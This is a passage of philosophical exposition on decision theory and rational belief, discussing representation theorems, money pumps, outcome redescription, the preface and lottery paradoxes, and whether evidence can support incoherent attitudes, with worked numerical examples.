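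A defender could make the weaker claim that people ought to act as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this claim only repeats the starting assumption that preferences ought to obey the axioms, so the theorem adds no support for it.

That seems right about the norm, but the theorem is still informative about description. There are infinitely many lotteries with three pizzas as prizes, yet three numbers can summarise how someone who obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms ranks them all. No such summary exists for the pizza buyer. This makes him harder to describe, but it doesn't by itself mean he is making a mistake.

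Decision theory may not need these theorems as its foundation. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* starts with probabilities and utilities and uses dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is sure to turn out better, to justify a version of the theory.

### The same preferences with other credences

The theorems don't show that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, even if the agent satisfies all the axioms. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences also fit credences that break those laws, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

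The walker deciding about an umbrella, for example, had credence 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. We could instead describe her confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1, which gives 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for no rain. These sum to 11, but certainty is only 10, so they break the addition rule even after we allow for the larger scale. If she decides by subtracting 1 from each number, dividing by 9, and using the results to weight the utilities, she still values leaving the umbrella at home at 7 and taking it at 8. Her choices would be the same under either description, so we couldn't use them to work out which is correct.

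Christensen tried to avoid the gap between representation and reality with a norm. He argued that someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer receiving a prize if B is true to receiving the same prize if A is true. He thought that, given preferences that satisfy the axioms, only probabilistic credences would meet this norm. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the norm constrains only the order of the credences. If credences p meet it, so do the numbers 1/(1 − p) − 2, which rank propositions in the same order but break every probability axiom. A credence of 0 becomes −1, a credence of one half becomes 0, and the numbers grow without limit as p approaches 1.

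Zynda accepted that these are merely different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that the only real features of someone's beliefs are therefore those that all the representations share. On his view, it can be a fact that the walker thinks no rain more likely than rain, but not that she thinks it much more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg object that this view rules out useful explanations. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take a little longer, presumably because the two credences are closer together. If only the order of credences were real, we couldn't explain the delay this way. It would also make no sense to say that one person is more confident of something than another, which is often how we explain why only one of them agrees to it.

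This objection is persuasive, but it relies on evidence that a representation theorem leaves out, such as how long people hesitate. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* develops Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing.

### Whether the loss is a reason to change

A pizza buyer who understands the pump might still ask why he should change his preferences. The obvious reason is that he is losing money for nothing. In a note to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) says she isn't sure that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. She published a more detailed argument for this doubt the same year.

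The buyer does prefer a mushroom slice to the same slice and a cent less. But he got from one to the other through a series of trades, each of which he also thought was an improvement, even at the price he paid. Grace asked why he should change his preferences because of the first judgement and ignore the others.

Her main example uses indifference. An agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with two apples, trades one for $2, then spends the $2 on two apples at $1 each. It now has three apples, and it was indifferent to each trade. The same trades in reverse take it from three apples to two. If it can also run up debts, combinations of these trades can take it from any whole number of apples and dollars to any other.

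Grace concluded that such an agent is, at least implicitly, indifferent between all of these amounts. Other goods may be affected too. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple to it and also two. So, by the agent's own values, losing an apple doesn't seem to be a reason to change its preferences. It could equally judge that it would be better to become more coherent or less coherent.

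Grace compared this to believing a contradiction. In classical logic, anything follows from P and not-P together. P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is, and "P or Q" together with not-P entails Q. Similarly, once an agent gives one thing two values, it can derive any value for anything. She noticed that neither result describes real people, who can have slightly inconsistent beliefs without thinking they believe everything, and slightly incoherent preferences without thinking they are indifferent between everything.

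The comparison is weaker than it looks. The consequences of someone's beliefs follow whether or not they accept them, but getting from indifference at each trade to indifference between two apples and three requires transitivity, and this agent's preferences aren't transitive. If it were truly indifferent between $1 and $2, it could be indifferent between each of them and an apple without any conflict, and it would have no reason to object to the loss. Its preferences conflict only if it prefers $2 to $1. In that case, it already prefers more to less, and it probably also prefers three apples to two when it compares them directly. It then has a reason to object to the loss, though Grace can still ask why that preference should override the ones that led to the trades.

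One reply to Grace is that the conflict can stay local. Someone might have thoroughly inconsistent views about how much one friendship matters compared with another but refuse to trade any friendship for money. The inconsistency would then have no effect on what they pay for apples. Grace herself suspected that an agent's incoherence could be limited in this way. It stays limited only if the agent doesn't chain trades between friendships and money, because a single good that it will exchange in both directions for money and for friendships would connect the two.

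Another reply is that agents with a memory will notice what is happening. Suppose a prize winner can have five lovely plates, the same five plates with ten ugly ones, or five mediocre plates. They might choose the larger set over the five lovely plates because it has more plates, and the mediocre plates over the larger set because their average quality is higher. For the same reason, they would choose the lovely plates over the mediocre ones. These preferences form a circle because different comparisons draw attention to different features. But if somebody charged them 25 cents for each swap, they would soon notice that three swaps had left them with the same plates and 75 cents less, and they would probably stop.

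The tie therefore breaks in favour of the direct comparison if the agent has a stable preference for more money, other things being equal. Most agents that care about the future do, since money helps with almost anything else they want. But the argument doesn't require money. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and still one orange, so she is worse off if she values apples at all.

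These replies explain why most incoherent people would want to change something once they saw the pump, but they don't show that incoherence itself gives anyone a reason to change. Each agent's reason comes from another preference, for more money or more apples, which it holds more firmly than its circular preferences. Someone without any such preference could accept Grace's argument and keep trading.

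### Redescribing the outcomes

The buyer can also defend himself by denying that his preferences are circular. Grace compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped the traveller for money, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out a method that removes any circle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences then have a consistent order:

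A when the alternative is B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A when the alternative is C

Here "≻" means "is preferred to". The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 would fit.

Relabelling the onion slice in this way wouldn't save the buyer's cent. He would still start and end with a mushroom slice, and have less money. We would just explain the loss by saying that his onion slice became less attractive to him when the seller offered mushroom. But if outcomes include the whole history of his choices, he may not be worse off at all. A mushroom slice after three swaps is then a different outcome from a mushroom slice after none, and he may like it better, perhaps because he enjoys making the seller swap slices.

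Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the problem with this defence precise in 2018. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the agent takes after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The agent maximises this function perfectly, so even a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser. Shah was arguing against the idea that coherence theorems show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. His construction also means that, if outcomes can include an agent's whole history, we learn nothing about its behaviour from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

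One could respond by counting only states of the world at a given time as outcomes. The buyer's preferences would then be circular again, but the traveller would also seem to have paid for nothing, as would anyone else who cares about how a result came about. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle what should count as an outcome, because it applies to whatever set of outcomes one chooses.

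Grace replies to Shah that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences as well as its behaviour. She imagines a software assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for one with morning classes, and later takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the mechanism behind the assistant's choices favours both better memberships and saving money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, then its preferences conflict. This is so even though an outside observer could explain its behaviour with a utility function that values exactly this sequence of deals.

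This is the same gap between representation and reality that Meacham and Weisberg illustrated with Holmes. The gap makes the triviality objection much less damaging, provided there is a fact about what the agent prefers that is independent of its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature counts as a preference, and Shah's objection still holds for an agent whose preferences are only patterns in its behaviour.

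John Broome answers by limiting how finely we may divide outcomes. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because turning it down to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle, yet they seem reasonable. They become transitive if we treat staying at home as one outcome when it is cowardly and another when it isn't.

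The buyer can be compared with Herb, an investor in one of Filipović's examples who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. The same trick makes his preferences transitive, so if it is always allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences.

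Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may draw his distinction because cowardice makes staying at home worse. A rule like this restricts which individual preferences are rational. Broome used this point in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) to criticise a view named after David Hume, on which no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are. He argued that a follower of Hume can't object to any pattern of choices without limiting how outcomes may be divided, and that accepting such limits means admitting that some individual preferences are irrational.

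It is hard to decide which differences count. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes it rational to distinguish the two ways of staying at home. If it does, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't count too. Filipović proposes giving up these finer distinctions and accepting that transitivity is required only in some kinds of decision.

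James Dreier suggested a different test in 1996, based on what the agent cares about. We ask whether Maurice cares how staying home relates to the option he would be turning down. If he doesn't, or if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational. Later critics doubt that this test gets every case right, but it fits Grace's point that what an agent actually cares about matters. By this test, a pizza buyer who cares only about toppings can't defend his circular preferences by redescribing his slices.

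## An author who believes every claim in the book and also that one is false

The pizza buyer had only taste to support his circular preferences, but beliefs can conflict even when the agent has good evidence for each of them. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives the best-known example. A writer believes each of the many statements in his new book. He believed everything in his earlier books too, and readers and reviewers found mistakes in those. So he also believes that something in the new book is false, and says so in the preface.

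Real authors take this position. Makinson quotes a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics in which R. L. Wilder thanks his colleagues and adds that the errors "to be found herein are not their fault".

The book makes statements s₁ to sₙ, and the preface adds that they are not all true. The writer knows that these n + 1 statements can't all be true together, yet he has reason to believe each of them. His research supports each statement in the book, and his record as an author supports the preface. Makinson makes the same point about philosophers. It is rash for a philosopher to declare all of his present views correct and sensible to expect some of them to turn out wrong, but that expectation makes his beliefs inconsistent.

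The lottery paradox is closely related. Someone believes of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, because it very probably will, and also believes that one of the tickets will win.

### Three hundred claims at 0.99

Suppose the book makes 300 claims and its author has credence 0.99 in each. She also treats them as independent, so that learning whether some are true would tell her nothing about the rest. Her credence that the whole book is true is then

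0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

and her credence that at least one claim is false is about 0.951.

To say what she believes, we need to link credence to full belief. On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis after John Locke, a rational person believes a proposition when their credence in it is high enough. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, credits this view to Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley. If the threshold is 0.95, and a credence of exactly 0.95 counts, the author believes all 300 claims and also believes that one of them is false.

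Her full beliefs are therefore inconsistent, but her credences are coherent, since they all come from a single probability function. By the converse Dutch book theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Suppose a bookie sells her a ticket on each claim for 0.99 and a ticket on the preface for 0.951, for a total of 297.951. If the book contains no errors or exactly one, 300 of her 301 tickets pay. She collects 299 with two errors and 298 with three, so she still profits. She loses money only if there are four or more errors. She can also rank her options by expected utility, just as the walker did with the umbrella.

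She gives up the rule that anyone who believes several things should believe their conjunction. She believes the conjunction of any five of her claims (credence 0.951) but not of any six (0.941). The exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. If her book had contained 298 claims, her credence in the preface would have been just under 0.95, too low for belief, and her beliefs would have been consistent.

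The assumption of independence matters more, because a credence of 0.99 in each claim is compatible with almost any credence that the whole book is true. If every claim relied on the same archive, and the author thought the archive was either entirely genuine or entirely forged, she could be 0.99 confident that the book had no errors at all, and would have no reason to write the preface. So it matters that Makinson's writer has a record of scattered mistakes.

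### How many beliefs it takes

A threshold doesn't excuse every inconsistency. If n propositions are jointly inconsistent, at least one is false in every world, so at most n − 1 are true. A coherent agent's credences in them add up to the number she expects to be true, and this can't be more than n − 1. If each credence is above a threshold t, the total is above nt, so

nt < n − 1, which means t < (n − 1)/n.

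For the author's 301 propositions, the bound is about 0.997, which is above 0.95. For three propositions it is 2/3, and for two it is 1/2, which rules out believing both a proposition and its negation at any threshold of one half or more. At a threshold of 0.95, a jointly inconsistent list needs at least 20 members, and if it has exactly 20, her credence in each must be exactly 0.95.

The same limit appears with an agent who would pay 0.95 for a ticket worth 1 if something she believes is true. Tickets on three jointly inconsistent beliefs would cost her 2.85 and pay at most 2, so she would be sure to lose money. Tickets on the author's 301 beliefs would cost 285.95 but could pay as much as 300.

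This explains why the preface seems so different from the case of the great cook who has just overcooked the eggs. The cook's case involves only three beliefs, and no coherent person could have a credence above 2/3 in all of them. The same limit applies to any three inconsistent claims in a longer list, so an author whose book contained three such claims couldn't defend herself by pointing to the other 297.

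David Christensen used the preface case in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) to argue that rational full beliefs need not be consistent. On his view, logic constrains rational belief through credences, which must obey the probability axioms. If the author's beliefs had to be consistent and include whatever follows from them, keeping her 300 claims would require her to believe that her book was free of errors. She would also have to believe that any reader who reported a mistake was wrong and, if she knew that every earlier book in her field had contained errors, that hers was the first without any. Her evidence is strongly against these conclusions.

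Short deductive arguments keep nearly all of their force on Christensen's view, despite the worry that proofs become pointless if someone may believe all the premises and reject the conclusion. If their credences are coherent, someone with credence 0.99 in each of two premises must have credence of at least 0.98 in anything that follows from them. With three premises the minimum is 0.97, and with 100 or more it is zero.

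### From full beliefs to probabilities

The threshold view starts from credences, but some philosophers doubt that people have exact credences at all. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, works in the opposite direction. He assumes only that a person has full beliefs, likes having true ones and dislikes having false ones. Each true belief earns R points, each false belief loses W points, and a proposition the person doesn't believe scores zero.

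One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A person whose beliefs are dominated is making a mistake by their own standards, and they can see this without knowing which world is actual. Easwaran requires only that beliefs not be dominated, and he doesn't directly require anything about evidence or consistency.

Some logical requirements follow anyway. If W is greater than R, believing both a proposition and its negation lowers the score by W − R in every world, compared with believing neither. If p entails q, someone who believes p but not q would never score worse by believing q instead of p, and would score better if q were true and p false.

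A larger set of inconsistent beliefs can score better than a consistent set. Suppose a raffle has three tickets, one of which will win, and someone believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, that ticket 3 will lose, and that one of them will win. Whichever ticket wins, three of these beliefs are true and one is false, for a score of 3R − W. Someone who believed only that one of the tickets would win would score R. The inconsistent beliefs are therefore certain to score higher if W is less than 2R, and lower if W is more than 2R.

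Easwaran then brings in a probability function P, purely as a tool. By its lights, believing p has an expected score of

R × P(p) − W × (1 − P(p)),

which is positive exactly when P(p) is greater than W/(R + W). He says that P represents a set of beliefs if the set includes everything with a probability above that threshold and nothing with a probability below it. Such a set has the highest expected score possible according to P. No other set can beat it in every world, because the other set would then have a higher expected score too. If P also gives every world some probability, no other set dominates it at all.

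In the raffle, the threshold reaches 2/3 when W is 2R, which matches the limit from the counting argument for three propositions. The author's threshold of 0.95 corresponds to W = 19R, so she minds a false belief nineteen times as much as she values a true one. If the book contains three errors, her 301 beliefs still score 241R despite being inconsistent, while believing none of them would score zero. Believing none would score higher only if the book had at least 16 errors.

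Since her credences represent her beliefs, Easwaran's theorem implies that no other set of beliefs dominates hers. A consistent set might score higher, but it isn't guaranteed to. Easwaran treats her beliefs as real and the probability function as a summary of them, so the credences needn't be in her head. Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg, had complained that many different functions fit the same agent. Easwaran welcomes this, because he never claimed that any one function was the agent's true state of mind.

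The construction doesn't work for every undominated set of beliefs. For four worlds and certain values of R and W, Easwaran found undominated sets that no probability function represents. This can't happen with four worlds if W is more than 3R, but he had no general proof for larger numbers of worlds.

A later theorem, which Rooyakkers restates and extends to plans for changing one's beliefs, uses a stronger condition that holds exactly when some probability function represents the beliefs. The condition is that no other set of beliefs scores higher in every world, however the propositions are weighted, as long as the ratio between the reward for truth and the penalty for error stays the same. The theorem also has a betting version. Suppose an agent buys tickets on whatever she believes and sells tickets on whatever she doesn't believe, always at the threshold price. She is safe from a Dutch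 book exactly when some probability function represents her beliefs. The author would be safe even if she bet in this crude way.

### Treating beliefs as certain

She would be open to a sure loss if she treated her beliefs as certainties. Suppose a bookie offers her a ticket that pays 100 if the book has no errors. She concludes from her 300 claims that the ticket is sure to pay, and buys it for 99. The bookie then offers a ticket that pays 100 if the book has an error. She concludes from the preface that this one is also sure to pay, and buys it for 99. She has paid 198 and will collect 100. If she had used her credences instead, she would have valued the first ticket at about 4.90 and the second at about 95.10, which add up to the 100 she will collect.

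Treating a belief as certain can lead to bad decisions even when no other belief conflicts with it. Suppose the book is a guide to mushrooms, and one of its 300 claims is that a certain mushroom is edible. Eating it would add 1 to the author's utility if she is right and subtract 1,000 if she is wrong. If the probability that she is right is 0.99, the expected utility of eating it is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so she shouldn't eat it, even though she believes it is edible. To make a decision like this, she needs to know how likely she is to be wrong, and she can't get that from the fact that she believes the claim.

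This is harder for Easwaran, whose agents may have no credences to fall back on. He acknowledges that his approach still needs an account of how beliefs guide action. A natural idea is to maximise expected utility with a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs, but many functions may represent the same beliefs, and the best choice can depend on which one is used. In the raffle, suppose W is 1.5R, which makes the threshold 0.6. The four beliefs then fit any probability between 0.2 and 0.4 that ticket 1 will win, provided neither of the other tickets has a probability above 0.4. If somebody offers to sell ticket 1 for 0.30 and the prize is worth 1, buying has the higher expected utility when that probability is above 0.30, and refusing does when it is below.

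Easwaran expects the range to narrow when an agent has a complicated pattern of beliefs about many possibilities. That seems likely, but the range may still be too wide to settle every choice. A single probability function can therefore describe the author's beliefs without telling us how she will act. To predict her actions, we need her credences, or at least her preferences between bets.

### Replies from those who require consistency

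Many philosophers still hold that rational beliefs must be consistent. Easwaran lists Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan, and Igor Douven with Timothy Williamson among those who have defended this view in response to the preface paradox.

In 1965 Makinson distinguished between calling each of a writer's beliefs rational and calling the whole set rational, and he tentatively suggested that the example shows only that each belief is rational. If so, the writer must change his beliefs to have a rational set, an implication Makinson called "perhaps unwelcome." This doesn't determine which belief the writer should give up, and by hypothesis he has good reasons for all of them. Makinson later changed his mind, and in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) he accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

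Another reply is that the writer's beliefs don't really conflict. In *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, Jacquette describes an author who thinks it highly probable that everything in the book is true and also highly probable that the book contains errors. Jacquette removes the inconsistency by indexing the two claims differently. That author needs some such remedy, because coherent credences can't make a proposition and its negation both highly probable. But the author with 300 claims is highly confident of each one separately and thinks it very improbable that everything in her book is true. Indexing doesn't change the fact that her claims and the preface can't all be true.

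A requirement of consistency may also follow from principles about knowledge. In *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, Carter and Goldstein start from the hypothesis that a person never comes to know less because their evidence becomes more accurate. They argue that, if this is true, nobody can be justified in believing a set of mutually inconsistent claims. Anyone who finds the preface case convincing could accept that implication and reject the hypothesis.

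Martin Smith, in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, questions the case. He agrees that an author should be humble, but she can be humble by writing that there might be errors, or that there probably are. Writing that there are errors goes further. Smith asks us to imagine a reviewer who said so merely because the book was long and ambitious. That would be inappropriate, and we would expect the reviewer to name some errors. The author has even better evidence for her claims than the reviewer does, so Smith doesn't see why she should be allowed to believe what the reviewer may not.

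This rests on a theory of justification in which high probability isn't enough. Smith holds, roughly, that someone has justification for believing a proposition if it is true in all the most normal worlds that fit their evidence. The propositions a person has justification for believing are therefore all true together in some world, so they must be consistent. An error in the book would mean that some carefully checked claim was false, which wouldn't be normal given the author's evidence, so she has no justification for believing the preface. In a fair lottery, every result is as normal as every other, so nobody has justification for believing that a particular ticket has lost.

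The reviewer example is less decisive than it looks. Smith himself observes that readers would assume the reviewer has evidence against particular claims. If so, the remark may be objectionable because it misleads them, and the reviewer could still reasonably believe it. Other versions of the case don't depend on a guess about the author's fallibility. Littlejohn (2024) imagines a visitor's book in which each of many friends writes an interesting fact, and the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. If it is reasonable to believe what a friend writes, it seems reasonable to believe the last entry too.

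### A quiz with one wrong answer

Smith accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. His example, which is similar to Littlejohn's, comes from Littlejohn and Julien Dutant. Anita answers 100 quiz questions and confidently believes every answer. The quizmaster, whom she trusts completely, tells her that exactly one answer is wrong but not which one. She could give up every answer, but then she would no longer believe that Sacramento is the capital of California. She could give up a few, but she would have to choose them more or less at random. Smith thinks keeping all of them may well be her best option, and is at least no worse than the others.

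This is easy to explain on the threshold view. Suppose Anita regarded her 100 answers as independent and was 0.98 confident of each, so she expected two mistakes. Now that she knows there is only one, her credence in each answer should rise to 0.99. Her credences in the answers then add up to 99, and she is certain that one answer is wrong. Her credences in these 101 jointly inconsistent propositions therefore add up to 100, the most that coherence permits.

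Smith can't say this, because on his theory Anita can't have justification for all 101 beliefs. He says instead that a belief can be rational without being justified, and illustrates this with a puzzle. Anita knows that one of two men always tells the truth and the other always lies. A reliable friend has told her that the man on the right is the truthful one. She then hears that man asked whether the other would claim to be the truth-teller, and he answers "No". Only the liar could give that answer, so her evidence now counts against her belief. But working this out takes time, and until she does, she does better to keep the belief than to drop it on a hunch.

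The quiz is similar, on Smith's account. Smith thinks that when people learn that at least one of several justified beliefs is false, they lose justification for whichever were the least justified. With a small adjustment, the principle also covers learning that exactly one is false. But Anita would find it very hard to apply, because she would have to compare the evidence for 100 answers and consider how they are connected. For example, two weakly supported answers might come from the same source, so that if one were wrong the other would be too. Since only one answer is wrong, neither of these is likely to be the wrong one. Because Anita can't do all this on the spot, she may keep her answers for now. The sensible way to restore consistency is to ask the quizmaster which answer was wrong, or to look things up.

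Smith thinks that the threshold view makes Anita too complacent, because she should feel some urge to sort out her beliefs. Most people would feel that urge, but a defender of the threshold view can explain it. Anita knows that she has a false belief and could probably find it with little effort, which gives her a good reason to look even if all of her beliefs are justified in the meantime.

The two views differ more sharply about someone who can do the comparison. If Anita's answers are independent and equally well supported, Smith's principle implies that she loses justification for all 100. He says she may keep them as long as she can't tell that this is so, but he accepts that she would have to give them all up if she correctly worked it out. He adds that she has no duty to try, and that new evidence would almost certainly reach her before she finished.

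That makes the problem rare in practice, but it is still a problem for the principle. Suppose the author knows that her 300 claims are independent and equally well supported, and a trustworthy fact-checker then tells her that at least one is false. Smith's principle would require her to stop believing any of them, although her credence in each would fall only from 0.99 to about 0.989.

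## A detective with good evidence for both of two contradictory conclusions

The author could rationally believe 301 jointly inconsistent propositions because coherence required only a small doubt about each. That doesn't work for a proposition and its negation, because coherent credences in the two can't both be above one half. Yet people do find good evidence on both sides of a question.

Suppose a detective spends Monday at a country house where someone has shot a guest. Two witnesses say they saw the vicar leave the library just after the shot, and the detective concludes that the vicar did it. On Tuesday he visits a hotel fifty miles away, where the register and the night porter place the vicar at the time of the murder, and the detective concludes that the vicar did not do it. Each day's evidence, taken alone, makes that day's conclusion 90% likely. He thinks about one part of the case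 at a time and hasn't noticed the conflict.

*Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons* (Schmidt 2023) describes two similar cases. Basna studies history and accepts her professors' arguments that historical facts are relative to the historian who interprets the sources. Later she studies philosophy and accepts her new professors' arguments that no facts are relative to anyone. The philosophers' arguments are better, but she has never compared them with the historians'.

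The other is Hercule Poirot. Miss Marple, who reached the crime scene before him, tells him that the evidence there points to the vicar, and he believes her because she is an expert. She has made a rare mistake. When Poirot examines the scene himself, he rightly concludes from the evidence that the vicar didn't do it. He is now rejecting a conclusion that he thinks the evidence supports, though his two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since evidence can point to the wrong person.

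### Coherence and reasons

People's attitudes are substantively irrational if their reasons don't support them, and structurally irrational if they clash with one another, as the great cook's beliefs did.

John Broome thinks that structural rationality has its own requirements. One of them is not to believe a proposition and its negation at the same time. The detective violates this requirement however good his evidence is. He could satisfy it by dropping either belief or both.

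Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argued that people have no general reason to follow such rules. On his account, the pressure we feel to be coherent comes from our beliefs about our reasons. If the detective thinks the hotel register is conclusive, he will feel that he has to believe the vicar is innocent, but he will feel this because of the register, not because of the value of coherence. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny called the idea of separate coherence requirements the "Myth of Formal Coherence".

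If rationality doesn't itself require coherence, we need another explanation of why contradictory beliefs look irrational. Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), as described in a review by Worsnip (2018), offers one. On his view, rationality consists in responding to the reasons that one's evidence provides. Drinking petrol is irrational if you have strong evidence that it is petrol, but not if it looks exactly like gin and tonic. Kiesewetter argues that such reasons never support every attitude in an incoherent set. If he is right, anyone with contradictory beliefs holds at least one that their evidence doesn't support, and we don't need a separate rule against holding both.

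His claim is easy to defend for a proposition and its negation. Evidence for the vicar's guilt counts equally against his innocence. The evidence from either day, Monday or Tuesday, could justify a belief only if it outweighed the evidence from the other. So the detective's reasons support at most one of his conclusions, and if the two days' evidence is equally strong, they support neither. The argument assumes only that the vicar can't be both guilty and innocent.

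Heinzelmann, in *Rationality is not coherence*, also favours an account based on reasons, because rules of coherence can conflict. Agamemnon believes both that he ought to sacrifice his daughter and that he ought to refrain. Another of Broome's rules requires people to intend whatever they believe they ought to do, if they think it is up to them. Agamemnon would therefore have to intend both to sacrifice her and to refrain, but a further rule forbids contradictory intentions. He could escape by giving up one of his beliefs, but Heinzelmann considers the case where his evidence favours each of them. A coherence account still has to call him irrational, and Broome has accepted that Agamemnon can't be rational.

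This objection is stronger against the rule about intentions than against the rule that the detective breaks. Agamemnon's beliefs might both be true if duties can conflict, but the detective's can't both be true because they contradict each other.

### Whether evidence can require incoherence

In *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, Worsnip calls Kiesewetter's claim about incoherent sets the "Guarantee Hypothesis". He thinks it is false, but not because of cases like the detective's.

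Preferences may provide the same kind of counterexample as the evidence that permitted credences of 0.61 and 0.4. If three dishes are each delicious in their own way, a diner's reasons could perhaps permit each of the pizza buyer's circular preferences. Kiesewetter could deny that reasons are ever this permissive, but Worsnip points out that Kiesewetter doesn't argue for this in general.

Someone's reasons might even require incoherent attitudes. Kiesewetter calls this idea "absurd", but Worsnip argues that one of Kiesewetter's own examples commits him to it. In the example, a smoker can't give up the intention to smoke or the belief that smoking requires buying cigarettes. Kiesewetter thinks the smoker still ought not to intend to buy any. If he is right, the smoker ought to intend to smoke, believe that this requires buying cigarettes, and not intend to buy them, which is a standard example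 of incoherence.

In Worsnip's main case, Miss Marple and her great-niece Mabel search a mansion after a murder. The clues don't favour any suspect, but Marple mistakenly tells Mabel that they support believing that the vicar did it. Mabel has excellent reason to trust her about what the clues support. Marple's testimony bears less directly on whether the vicar did it, because evidence can mislead. Even an infallible oracle who reported only what the evidence supported would leave some doubt about the vicar. So there should be some version of the case in which Marple's testimony is strong enough to settle what Mabel's evidence supports but too weak to settle who did it. If Mabel follows her evidence on both questions, she will believe that it calls for believing that the vicar did it, but suspend judgement on whether he did.

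One could reply that evidence can't support two contradictory conclusions. Worsnip thinks the only plausible explanation would be that evidence can't support a combination of attitudes if the combination is incoherent. Coherence would then help determine what reasons people have, so we couldn't explain it away by appealing to reasons. Other philosophers accept that Mabel's evidence supports both conclusions and conclude that nothing is wrong with her. Worsnip thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that attitudes can't be irrational if the evidence supports them. But his own argument relies on the judgement that Mabel is irrational, and someone who sees no fault in her has no reason to accept it.

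Worsnip once thought there was no answer to what Mabel should do, but he now thinks she should choose coherence. She can't know that her evidence is misleading her about what it supports, so she has an excuse for failing to follow it exactly. She has no such excuse for incoherence, because she can see that it makes no sense to think her evidence calls for a belief without holding that belief.

The detective's case is simpler. Worsnip himself finds it "fairly plausible" that evidence never sufficiently supports both a proposition and its negation. Each of the detective's conclusions is supported only relative to part of what he knows, and he has to work out what to conclude from all of it.

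### Combining the evidence

The most straightforward answer is to combine everything into one credence. Suppose that guilt and innocence were equally likely before Monday. Since Monday's evidence alone would raise the probability of guilt to 0.9, it must be nine times as likely to turn up if the vicar is guilty as if he is innocent. Tuesday's evidence must be nine times as likely if he is innocent. If the two days' evidence is otherwise unconnected, the ratios multiply:

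odds of guilt = 1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1

His credence in each conclusion should therefore be 0.5. These credences are coherent, so no one can make a Dutch book against him, and the conflict is gone. If the hotel evidence were three times as strong, with a ratio of 27, the odds of guilt would be 9/27, or one to three, and his credence in guilt would be 0.25. Basna's credences should similarly move towards the philosophers' view once she compares the arguments.

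Someone who had never heard of the vicar might also have a credence of 0.5 in guilt, but the detective would respond differently to news. If he found out that Monday's witnesses had invented their story, only the hotel evidence would remain, and his credence would fall to 0.1. Someone who had never relied on the witnesses would stay at 0.5. A full probability function includes these conditional credences, so it can represent what the detective has learned even though the single number can't.

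The detective can also use the combined evidence to decide how to act. Suppose that arresting the vicar has utility 1 if he is guilty and −4 if he is innocent, and that leaving him alone has utility 0. An arrest then has the higher expected utility only if the probability of guilt is above 0.8. At 0.5, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so the detective should leave the vicar alone for now.

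This is the best solution when it is available, but the detective has to consider both days' evidence at once and know roughly how strong each day's evidence is. A real detective may have no idea whether a night porter's word should count for nine to one or two to one.

### Suspending judgement

Before he weighs the evidence, the detective might notice only that his two conclusions can't both be true. Schmidt argues that this gives the detective a reason to suspend judgement on both, so that he can look into the case again with an open mind.

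She denies that this reason is evidence about the vicar, because the clash between the detective's beliefs doesn't change the probability of either conclusion. She also distinguishes it from a reason for him to distrust his own thinking. A pilot who learns that she is probably short of oxygen, which impairs arithmetic, has weaker grounds for relying on her calculation that she has enough fuel. The detective's witnesses and register, however, are as good as they were, but he has a stronger reason to do something other than believe. Similarly, a hungry man outside a good pizzeria who remembers that he promised to walk a friend's dog should go and walk it, even though the pizza is still good.

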